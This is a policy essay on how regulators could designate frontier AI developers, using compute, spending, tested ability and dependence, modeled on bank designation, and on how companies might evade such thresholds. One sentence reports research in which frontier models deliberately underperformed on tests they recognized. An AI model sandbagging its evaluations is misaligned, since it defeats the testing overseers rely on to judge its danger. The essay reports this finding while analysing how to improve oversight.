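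Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one camp that favors well-designed thresholds, another that rejects them, and a third that would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. Despite its criticism, Epoch AI still sees advantages in compute, partly because regulators can compare it across companies. It also expects frontier abilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute.

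That last point suggests that a compute threshold should work fairly well for finding the developers that will reach a dangerous ability first. It is much worse at finding those that reach the same ability a year later with a fraction of the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses whether to set the threshold above, at or below the current frontier, and the answer depends on which of these groups the regulator wants to catch.

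### Small firms and published models

A spending trigger misses many of the same latecomers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Z.ai had 2025 revenue of $104.8 million and losses of $680 million. Its costs were probably less than $800 million, so it could not have spent $1 billion on R&D that year. Unless it planned to spend much more in 2026, it would have been exempt when it released GLM-5.2 in June.

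Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking at the time of its tests. The model trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the gap at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the top open model. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 found it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

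These results support part of the case for classifying large developers, because the biggest spenders still reach new abilities first. But a law that covered only them would gain the public only a few months. Any ability dangerous enough to justify oversight of a closed model in February 2026 was nearly matched by June in a model that a much smaller company gave away. The White House's voluntary testing framework seems to have the same gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework did not cover open models in August.

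Published models also make it harder to say who the developer is. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Cursor, an American coding start-up, had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot did the expensive initial training, while Cursor adapted the model and sold it. A spending test applied separately to each company might cover neither.

Spending is also a poor measure of danger. A company can spend $1 billion on a mediocre model, while a rival with better methods gets a more dangerous one for a tenth of the price. A fixed dollar amount also goes out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected their trigger to need changing much less often than a compute threshold. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing about fourfold a year, matching the estimate cited earlier for frontier training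 compute. It went from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarter's rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion about every nine days, though some of the money pays for serving customers. The trigger may still suit the industry, because few companies can raise such sums, but legislators would need to review it as often as a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan recognize that their approach could leave out dangerous models behind the frontier. They reply that the largest developers would still need special oversight, since new kinds of risk would appear first in their models. They admit they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, and warn that strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. This is a fair defense of classifying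 large developers for some purposes, but the law would need another way to deal with a company like Z.ai.

### Classifying by tested ability

The most direct approach is to test a model for the ability that worries officials. The California Report compares this with the American limit on lead in children's products, which depends on a laboratory test and applies to both small and large manufacturers. It recommends matching a threshold to its purpose, so a law against misuse would naturally use test results. A hacking test, for example, would decide which models to cover by how well they hack, regardless of their cost.

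Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly object that such a trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, or not to disclose them, because finding one would bring heavy duties. The public currently relies on developers for much of what it knows about AI risks, so this could leave everyone worse informed. They also doubt that experts agree enough on which properties are dangerous, or how to measure them, for the whole law to depend on a test. They would consider duties for a model that clearly shows some highly dangerous ability, but urge caution in writing them.

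Another difficulty is that a test of the finished model would come too late to trigger a duty to protect the weights from theft during training. Tests may also understate what a model can do. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research in which frontier models deliberately did worse on tests that they recognized.

Legislators can counter developers' incentive to avoid testing by imposing more requirements, rather than fewer, on models that have been tested little. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, and requiring stronger safeguards when the total is low. Hours count for more if the testers are independent and have good access. With the paper's sample weights, 1,000 hours of independent testing with full access to the model's internals would count as 1,000, but they would count as 200 if the testers could only send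 it questions. The measure could still reward long, unimaginative testing, although Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier work.

Government testing also helps, since officials have no reason to avoid bad news about someone else's product. CAISI and AISI have shown that they can assess an open-weight model and publish the results. To test a closed model before its release, they would need the developer's cooperation, and they could use a compute or spending threshold to decide which developers to ask. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for this kind of division of labor, because compute and capability thresholds have different functions and cannot replace each other. ARI proposes a similar division over time, in which the regulator would start with ARI's compute and spending tests and adopt a definition based on capabilities once CAISI had helped develop a workable one.

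### Regulating the activity instead

In finance, opponents of designation often prefer to regulate a risky practice wherever it occurs, as the SEC did when it limited hard-to-sell assets in all mutual funds. A similar rule for AI could require safety tests from anyone who publishes a model's weights, or human approval whenever an AI agent controls a power grid. Officials would not have to choose which companies to designate, so small and large firms would have the same duties if they did the same thing.

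Such a rule can apply much more widely than its drafters intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined these decisions so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also point out that some dangers arise during training, when there are no users to regulate, and that users can rarely detect a fault introduced in training.

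A rule based on what developers do would avoid some of these problems. For example, ARI wants covered developers to send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research. An activity-based version would require these reports from a company of any size that had automated its research to a certain degree.

But regulators have to identify a dangerous activity before they can write a rule for it, which is hard when nobody knows what next year's models will do. Some agency must also have the power to enforce the rule. When FSOC worried about money market funds, it could turn to the SEC, but no American agency has comparable authority over AI in general. Activity rules look most useful for dangers that are well understood, such as giving an AI system control of equipment that can hurt people.

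### Importing bank supervision

Some proposals borrow from finance more directly. ARI wants a permanent team of government examiners to review each covered developer's safety practices, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Other officials would test the models. ARI wants both because a developer may not respond when a test shows that its model has crossed a danger level, and examiners can discover that a developer never ran the test.

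Mehta's proposal goes further and copies the "macro-prudential" side of bank regulation, which deals with risks that build up across a whole industry. It concerns the AI systems that developers use internally, which are often their most capable and which few laws cover. Developers, outside researchers and government testers would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, who would pass the reports to specialist teams with plans already prepared. The coordinator would also look for problems that developers share. If the same trick defeated two developers' safeguards in a short period, the others could check their own systems before an attacker tried it on them.

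Requirements would tighten when AI capabilities across the industry were advancing unusually fast and relax when progress slowed, much as regulators can make banks hold more capital during a lending boom. The strictest requirements would apply to a "Systemically Important AI Institution," a laboratory whose failure or compromise would damage the AI ecosystem because of its capabilities, concentration of compute or role in other companies' systems. This definition covers both dependence and danger, so a company could qualify because hospitals rely on it or because its model is exceptionally powerful, though the safeguards would differ.

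Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. An auditor can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but there is no equivalent record for AI capability. Investors and trading partners constantly reassess a bank's risk in the prices they charge it, but no market does this for an AI model's safety. AI also changes within weeks or months, while credit cycles take years. Banking regulators needed decades of reports before they could measure the connections between banks, and nobody has collected such data for AI. Mehta also recognizes that borrowing banking's methods could look rigorous while giving false assurance, and would start with a voluntary pilot to test whether the measurements work.

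That pilot seems worthwhile mainly for the shared reports, which could let a coordinator spot the same attack at two laboratories without first giving either a precise score. The scores need much more evidence before a regulator uses them to decide who faces heavier duties.

### Five developers and one score

An invented example shows how much a score depends on choices that cannot be settled with the data. Alder is a large laboratory with many customers. Birch is a small company with an efficient model that is very good at hacking. Cedar publishes open-weight models. Dogwood's older model is built into business software that customers find hard to replace. Elm trains huge models for its own research and sells nothing.

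| | Largest training run (FLOP) | Hacking tasks solved, out of 100 | Users | Days for customers to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 × 10^26 | 80 | 400 million | 50 |
| Birch | 5 × 10^24 | 76 | 4 million | 5 |
| Cedar | 10^26 | 60 | 120 million | 5 |
| Dogwood | 5 × 10^25 | 20 | 300 million | 100 |
| Elm | 4 × 10^26 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

The Basel method scores a bank by its share of the industry's total, but shares make little sense for test results. Here, a developer's score in each column is its figure as a percentage of the highest figure in that column. Birch solved 76 tasks and the leader solved 80, so Birch scores 95 for ability, while its compute score is 1. The regulator averages the four scores and covers any developer whose average is at least 50.

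The table below shows the overall scores under four sets of weights. "Mostly compute" and "mostly ability" each give the named measure 70 percent of the weight and the other three 10 percent each. "Mostly dependence" gives users and switching time 40 percent each and the other two measures 10 percent each. Scores in bold are high enough for coverage.

| | Equal weights | Mostly compute | Mostly ability | Mostly dependence |
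|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | **88** | **95** | **95** | **80** |
| Birch | 26 | 11 | **67** | 12 |
| Cedar | 33 | 25 | **58** | 24 |
| Dogwood | **53** | 27 | 36 | **74** |
| Elm | 43 | **65** | **71** | 17 |

Only Alder qualifies under every set of weights. Equal weights exempt Birch, Cedar and Elm, the three companies whose models are closest to Alder's at hacking, but cover Dogwood, whose model is by far the worst at it. In an average, a low score on one measure can offset a high score on another, so Birch is exempt because it has few users, even though a hacker needs only one copy of its model.

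A relative score can also take a company off the list when it has become no safer. Suppose Alder improves its model without using more compute, and it solves all 100 hacking tasks. Cedar still solves 60, but its ability score falls from 75 to 60. Under the "mostly ability" weights, its overall score drops from 58 to 47.5, and Cedar leaves the list even though its model hasn't changed. Scoring ability against a fixed standard would prevent this.

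Mehta's main measure of how much harm a misaligned model could do, "effective compute-at-risk," multiplies effective compute by the model's autonomy and its reach into other systems, which makes a low figure matter even more. Elm's reach is zero, so its result would be zero despite its enormous model. To prevent this, Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models. With a minimum of 0.05 and an autonomy of 0.9, Elm's result would be 1.8 × 10^25, about 4 percent of Alder's if Alder had the maximum autonomy and reach. Birch, with an autonomy of 0.95 and a reach of 0.01, would get about one ten-thousandth of Alder's result, unless the regulator gave it credit for efficient training. A low result may be reasonable for a misaligned model with few connections to other systems, but it would badly understate the danger of someone misusing Birch's model.

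The data would be uncertain too. Cedar can count downloads, but once people run their own copies, it may not know how many users it has. The California Report notes that this makes thresholds based on use hard to apply to open models.

A regulator could avoid most of these problems by assessing dangerous abilities and dependence separately, without weighing numbers of users against solved hacking tasks. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm would have duties such as testing and protection against theft to address dangerous abilities. Alder and Dogwood would have duties such as making backup plans and warning of outages to address dependence.

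### Would the label promise a rescue?

When regulators named banks as systemically important, the banks' market value rose, perhaps because investors thought governments would rescue them. An AI label could have a similar effect, depending on why a company is listed. A government has no reason to save a company just because its model is good at hacking, though it would care who bought the model's weights in a bankruptcy. But if a company is listed because the country would struggle without it, lenders may expect a rescue.

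That message could be exaggerated for many AI developers. Fortune reported in July that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase had halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Kimi and GLM models. At one point that month, the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers reach many models through one interface, were all from Chinese companies. OpenRouter's customers are unusually well prepared to switch, and a utility with an AI control system would need much longer. But if most of a developer's customers can leave in a few days, officials have little reason to rescue it to protect those customers.

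Pressure for a rescue could also come from suppliers and lenders, whether or not the developer is designated. Anthropic's nearly $10 billion in quarterly spending is income for the companies that provide its chips and data centers. If a developer of that size suddenly stopped paying, the losses could reach those companies and the banks and investors that had lent to them, much as AIG's failure would have hurt its creditors. A measure of users or model ability would miss this danger. Officials would have to look at contracts and debts, as FSOC's committee has recommended for the cloud companies.

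Money might not solve the problem anyway. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of cash, but Mehta points out that no similar tool exists for a misaligned AI system that has already spread. Although a loan could keep a bankrupt developer's computers running, it could not repair a corrupted model or recall stolen weights.

For a developer on the dependence list, the better protection is a plan that keeps customers working if the company fails. Mehta adapts the "living wills" that large banks write, asking AI companies to plan how they would safely interrupt or retire a model. This planning would also reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. A regulator could also require the developer to help customers test a replacement, or to let another operator run the model temporarily. If Dogwood's customers could switch in five days instead of 100, the government could much more easily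 let Dogwood fail, and its lenders would have less reason to expect a rescue.

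## How AI developers could avoid classification, and what would prevent it

Avoidance of frontier AI laws is still mostly a prediction. No developer is publicly known to have split up its business or limited the size of a training run to avoid being covered, but there has been little time for evidence to appear. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not fine model providers until August. In the best-documented case of resistance, Meta openly refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported, but the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs.

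Developers also have ordinary reasons to do things that would help them avoid a law. OpenAI apparently used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor because another kind of training gave better returns. A regulator who saw only the lower total could not tell whether the developer was being efficient or avoiding the law, so a good rule should not depend on why a developer's training compute fell.

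### Dividing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the simplest way to avoid a spending threshold such as the $1 billion one in their sample rule. A laboratory that spends $2.7 billion a year on research and development could set up three companies that spend $900 million each. None would cross the threshold, although the same people would be doing the same work.

The usual answer is to add up the figures of affiliated companies. SB 53 does this with revenue, applying its $500 million threshold to what a developer and its affiliates earned "collectively" (DLA Piper, 2025).

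Suppose one parent owns two companies. Company L trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $80 million, and Company S sells access to the model and earns $450 million. Their combined revenue is $530 million, so L must publish a safety framework and can face fines. If only L's own revenue counted, it would be in the tier with lighter requirements.

The result depends on what counts as an affiliate. The standard definition, used in a federal energy rule (eCFR, *§ 358.3 Definitions*), covers any entity that controls a company, is controlled by it or shares its controlling owner. If an unrelated distributor earned the $450 million and paid L $80 million of it, L would count only the $80 million. The arrangement could be honest reselling or a way to keep L's revenue low.

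Lawmakers can define control as holding a set percentage of a company's shares. Under the merger-notification rules of the FTC, a US competition regulator, anyone who holds at least 50 percent of a company's voting shares controls it. If two developers each own half of a joint venture, both control it. But if three developers each own a third, none would control it, and the venture might count as independent.

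US banking law has a lower, more flexible test. A company controls a bank if it holds 25 percent of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find control below that level if a company has a "controlling influence" over the bank. This test would cover the three-way venture, but it gives ordinary minority investors less certainty.

The definition of an affiliate in the July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act needs to be fixed. It mentions only control "through an intermediary," which, read literally, includes a company two levels above the developer but not a parent that owns the developer directly. The text also does not define control.

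The same bill would require a privately held large developer to name everyone who has owned at least 5 percent of it at any time in the past five years. This would help officials find companies with a shared owner. But a developer that concealed its affiliates to stay below the threshold would never file this disclosure.

Courts have other ways to deal with companies that are separate only on paper. Under the integrated-enterprise test in labor law, a court can treat several companies as one employer if they share owners, managers, operations and control of staff. In veil piercing, a court makes owners pay a company's debts because they misused it as a shell. Bankruptcy courts sometimes pool the assets and debts of related companies, which is called substantive consolidation. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite these doctrines, along with the banking tests, as techniques the law has developed against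 such schemes.

The integrated-enterprise test fits AI best, because a laboratory that split into separate companies would probably still share researchers, code and chips among them. Veil piercing usually comes after the harm, which is too late for a safety duty that applies during training. It could still help collect penalties from a parent company, since SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when setting a developer's tier but doesn't make the parent pay the developer's fines. A statute could avoid the need for a veil-piercing lawsuit by making the parent jointly responsible from the start.

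### Hiring the staff and licensing the model

A company can acquire most of an AI developer's staff and rights to its technology without buying the developer itself. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI developer Inflection and most of its staff, and licensed its models. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, and Inflection continued as a separate company. That September, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the deal still counted as a merger, because Microsoft had gained the team and its know-how as well as rights to the technology. The regulator then cleared the deal on competition grounds.

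Neither the EU's rules for models nor the state laws applied when Microsoft made its deal, so it was not avoiding a frontier AI law. A similar deal today could exploit a gap in SB 53. Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model, then transfers its researchers and a licence for the model to Company B, which has never trained a frontier model. B owns no shares in the laboratory, so the two are not affiliates. The laboratory is still the frontier developer, but it has few people left to carry out its duties. B runs the model for millions of customers but did not train it, so B might have no duties until it started a large training run of its own.

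The July FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to update its registration when the ownership of a frontier model changed, but a licence does not change ownership and so would not trigger this requirement. A better rule would transfer the developer's duties to any company that obtained the right to run a covered model and hired a substantial part of the team that built it. Customers who license a model without hiring its makers would be unaffected.

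### Dividing the training

The most detailed rules on counting compute are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

A provider must generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run begins as work on the same model, even after release. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it and later adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Renaming the model does not reset the count, and work a contractor does on the provider's behalf is included. A provider that starts from existing weights, or merges several models,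 must also include the compute that went into them.

A different rule applies when an independent company modifies someone else's model. The company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below that level. The threshold spares many small businesses that adapt a model for their own products from a provider's obligations, but it also leaves a way to avoid classification.

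Suppose a company further trains another developer's model, which was originally trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that compute is about 2.67 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Units of 10^24 FLOP | Just below a third | Just above a third |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Extra training by the second company | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Extra training as a share of the original | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Total for the modified model | 10.6 | 10.7 |
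| Is the second company a provider? | No | Yes |
| Who must notify the Commission? | Apparently nobody | The second company |

Both totals exceed 10^25 FLOP. In the first case, though, the original developer's model is below the threshold and the second company isn't a provider, so neither seems to have the duties for systemic risk. The same gap exists for any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still intervene if it learned that the model existed, because one third is only an indicative criterion. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk.

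The larger the original model, the more compute another company can add without reaching the one-third limit. If the original took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the company could add 1.6 × 10^25, which is more than the EU's threshold for an entire model. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a bigger model. That makes sense for routine adaptation, but 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training aimed at hacking could be dangerous whatever the size of the original.

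Several companies could also share the work of modifying a model. If two of them each added 30 percent of the original compute, the total would rise by 60 percent, but each could say that it had stayed below a third. A regulator could prevent this by adding up successive modifications, at least when the companies are affiliates or work together. To close the gap in the table, the law could also make any company that takes a model's total compute past 10^25 responsible for the model, with an exemption for trivial changes.

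The guidelines handle missing information well. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it must use a third of 10^23 FLOP as its limit, or a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk. In the example, this would lower the limit from 2.67 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22, which gives the company a strong reason to ask for the original's compute figure.

In the United States, the July FRONTIER Act, like California's law, counts later training as well as the original run, including any that the developer applies to a "preceding foundation model." This could cover a company that builds on someone else's model, but the Act sets no minimum for the company's own contribution. A business that slightly adjusted a model already above 10^26 operations might be unsure whether it had become a frontier developer.

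### Teachers, students and estimates

Distillation could reduce a provider's compute count far more, because the Commission does not require the provider to include the compute used to train the teacher model. The provider must still include the compute used to generate private training data for the student with the teacher, even data the provider discards. If the teacher generates 100 examples and the provider keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

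Suppose training a student model takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating its training examples with a teacher model takes another 4 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the developer made the examples public, the total would fall to 7 × 10^24, because the guidelines exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access. Even if the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, none of that would count in either case.

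Few developers would give rivals valuable data just to avoid a rule. Not counting the teacher model when classifying its students matters more, especially if the developer never releases the teacher. Most EU duties apply only to models on the market, so a developer might keep its best model in-house, sell only the students and have no systemic-risk duties for any of them. The Commission could reply that internal use counts as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a product, and that teaching a commercial model qualifies.

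Counting all of a teacher model's training toward its student's total would cover too many small models. A narrower rule could require developers to notify the regulator when a student of a covered model scores close to its teacher on tests of dangerous abilities. The regulator could then use the test results to decide whether to cover the student.

A provider can honestly estimate that its training compute is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is above it. The Commission accepts an estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider that reports 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.2 × 10^25. The provider must record its method and assumptions. A stricter rule would require notice as soon as the top of the error range crossed the threshold, which with a 30 percent margin would cover any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

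### Changing the time or place

A developer can delay some duties by using a model internally before release, so California has good reason to require reports on the risks of internal use. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) exempts these reports from the state's public records law, which should make developers more candid. The July FRONTIER Act would require such reports every three months unless the developer and the regulator agreed on another reasonable schedule. The licensed verifiers would also examine internal use at the largest developers.

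A developer could also delay classification by moving revenue into the next year. One on course to earn $510 million this year could postpone a $20 million sale from December to January and spend another year in California's lighter tier. It would gain much less from such a delay under the FRONTIER Act, which uses 36-month totals.

Moving abroad is a poor way to avoid the EU's rules, because they cover models that reach the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The foreign developer is the provider and has the legal duties, even if its model arrives inside another company's software. If the developer has clearly prohibited distribution and use in the EU, the company that brings the software there becomes the model's provider and takes on those duties.

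The American texts depend more on who trained the model. If a US company's foreign subsidiary does the training, the parent could argue that only the subsidiary is a frontier developer, and the subsidiary might have no American property from which to collect a fine. The EU guidelines offer a solution to this too. A company that has another company develop a model for it, and places that model on the market itself, is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

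### Would evasion be obvious?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so bad-faith attempts at evasion would probably be "particularly obvious." Global banking is a useful test of this claim because there are only 29 G-SIBs and supervisors know them well. Banks still lowered their year-end figures for years. The ECB published evidence of this in 2018. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages instead, and it finalised its changes only in October 2026.

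The practice was visible in the totals, but proving why any one bank had done it was much harder. Even with detailed data, Naylor and colleagues could attribute only about half of the fall in derivatives to the rules. The banks also had no need to hide what they did, because the official formula used year-end figures. Regulators can therefore notice avoidance but be unable to stop it until they change the rule.

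The claim is more convincing for the scheme Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. A developer that split itself into several companies would leave traces in contracts and company registers, and its employees would know. A developer that omitted some operations from its compute total would leave far fewer traces, especially since the EU and the United States mostly rely on what companies report. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to try to keep models just below compute thresholds, and regulators to respond with burdensome audits. They treat this as a reason to prefer a spending threshold, but that would also need auditors, to decide which salaries and chips count as research.

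Lesser-known companies just above the threshold have the most to gain from reporting lower research spending. Nobody would believe that OpenAI spends less than $1 billion a year on research, but a company that spends $1.1 billion could get below that threshold with a few accounting choices, and outsiders may not be watching it closely.

### The costs of a broad power

Legislators could let officials disregard any arrangement that a company made to avoid the law. FSOC has such a power over financial companies and has never used it. A broad version for AI could do harm even if officials never used it. A start-up that wanted to sell its robotics division would have to guess how an official might later interpret its motives, and the buyer might demand a lower price or abandon the deal. Tests for whether one company controls another can also be too broad. If a 10 percent stake counted as control,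 a fund with small stakes in six laboratories could turn all six into affiliates, even though it ran none of them.

A greater danger is that officials could enforce a rule against evasion selectively. In the Anthropic dispute, the secretary threatened a designation to win a contract term. An official with a vague power to call a reorganization "evasion" could use it in the same way, and could overlook an identical reorganization at a favored company. Rules that simply add up affiliates' figures are safer because they apply to every company and don't require officials to judge motive.

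Regulators still need some discretion to deal with schemes that legislators did not foresee. The law could require them to find in writing that the arrangement left the danger largely unchanged, and to give the company a chance to reply. A company planning a sale could ask in advance for a binding answer, which the regulator would give within perhaps 30 days.

### A model clause

A workable clause would use arithmetic for the common cases and judgement for the rest. Averages suit figures that rise and fall, such as a bank's short-term borrowing or a chatbot's daily users, but they understate fast-growing spending. A developer that spent $100 million, $400 million and $1.6 billion in three successive years would average $700 million and fall below a $1 billion threshold, despite exceeding it in the third year. Using the highest 12-month total makes more sense for revenue and spending.

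The rules for removing a designation can borrow from the EU guidelines. The Commission does not accept added safeguards as grounds for exempting a model, because the risk remains and someone must keep managing it. If the Commission accepts that a model lacks systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially. Companies that actually reduce their risk, as GE Capital did, should still be able to have their designation removed.

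In plain words, the clause could read as follows. Legislators would adjust the numbers to suit the duties.

1. A developer must add its affiliates' revenue and AI spending to its own, and count all their work on the same model together. Anyone who holds 25 percent of a company's votes controls it unless they prove otherwise. Companies that share managers, researchers and model weights count as one developer.
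2. A company that gains the right to run a covered model and hires a substantial part of its team takes on the developer's duties for that model. A controlling parent is jointly responsible for its subsidiary's duties and fines.
3. For revenue and spending, a developer must use its highest total for any 12 consecutive months in the past three years. For users and other figures that fluctuate, it must use the daily average over the past year.
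4. A developer must notify the regulator within two weeks of learning that it will cross a threshold, or that it might do so within the margin of error of its estimate. A covered developer must also give notice before any sale, licence or reorganization that would take it below a threshold.
5. The regulator may disregard any other arrangement that takes a developer below a threshold but leaves the danger largely unchanged. It must give written reasons and let the developer reply first. The developer can appeal to a court.
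6. A covered developer remains covered until it shows that the danger has fallen. A lower number is not enough by itself. The evidence could be independent tests in which its models lack the abilities that justified coverage, or proof that its customers can now switch to another supplier without serious disruption. The regulator must decide within 120 days, and a developer that leaves must report the same figures for two more years.
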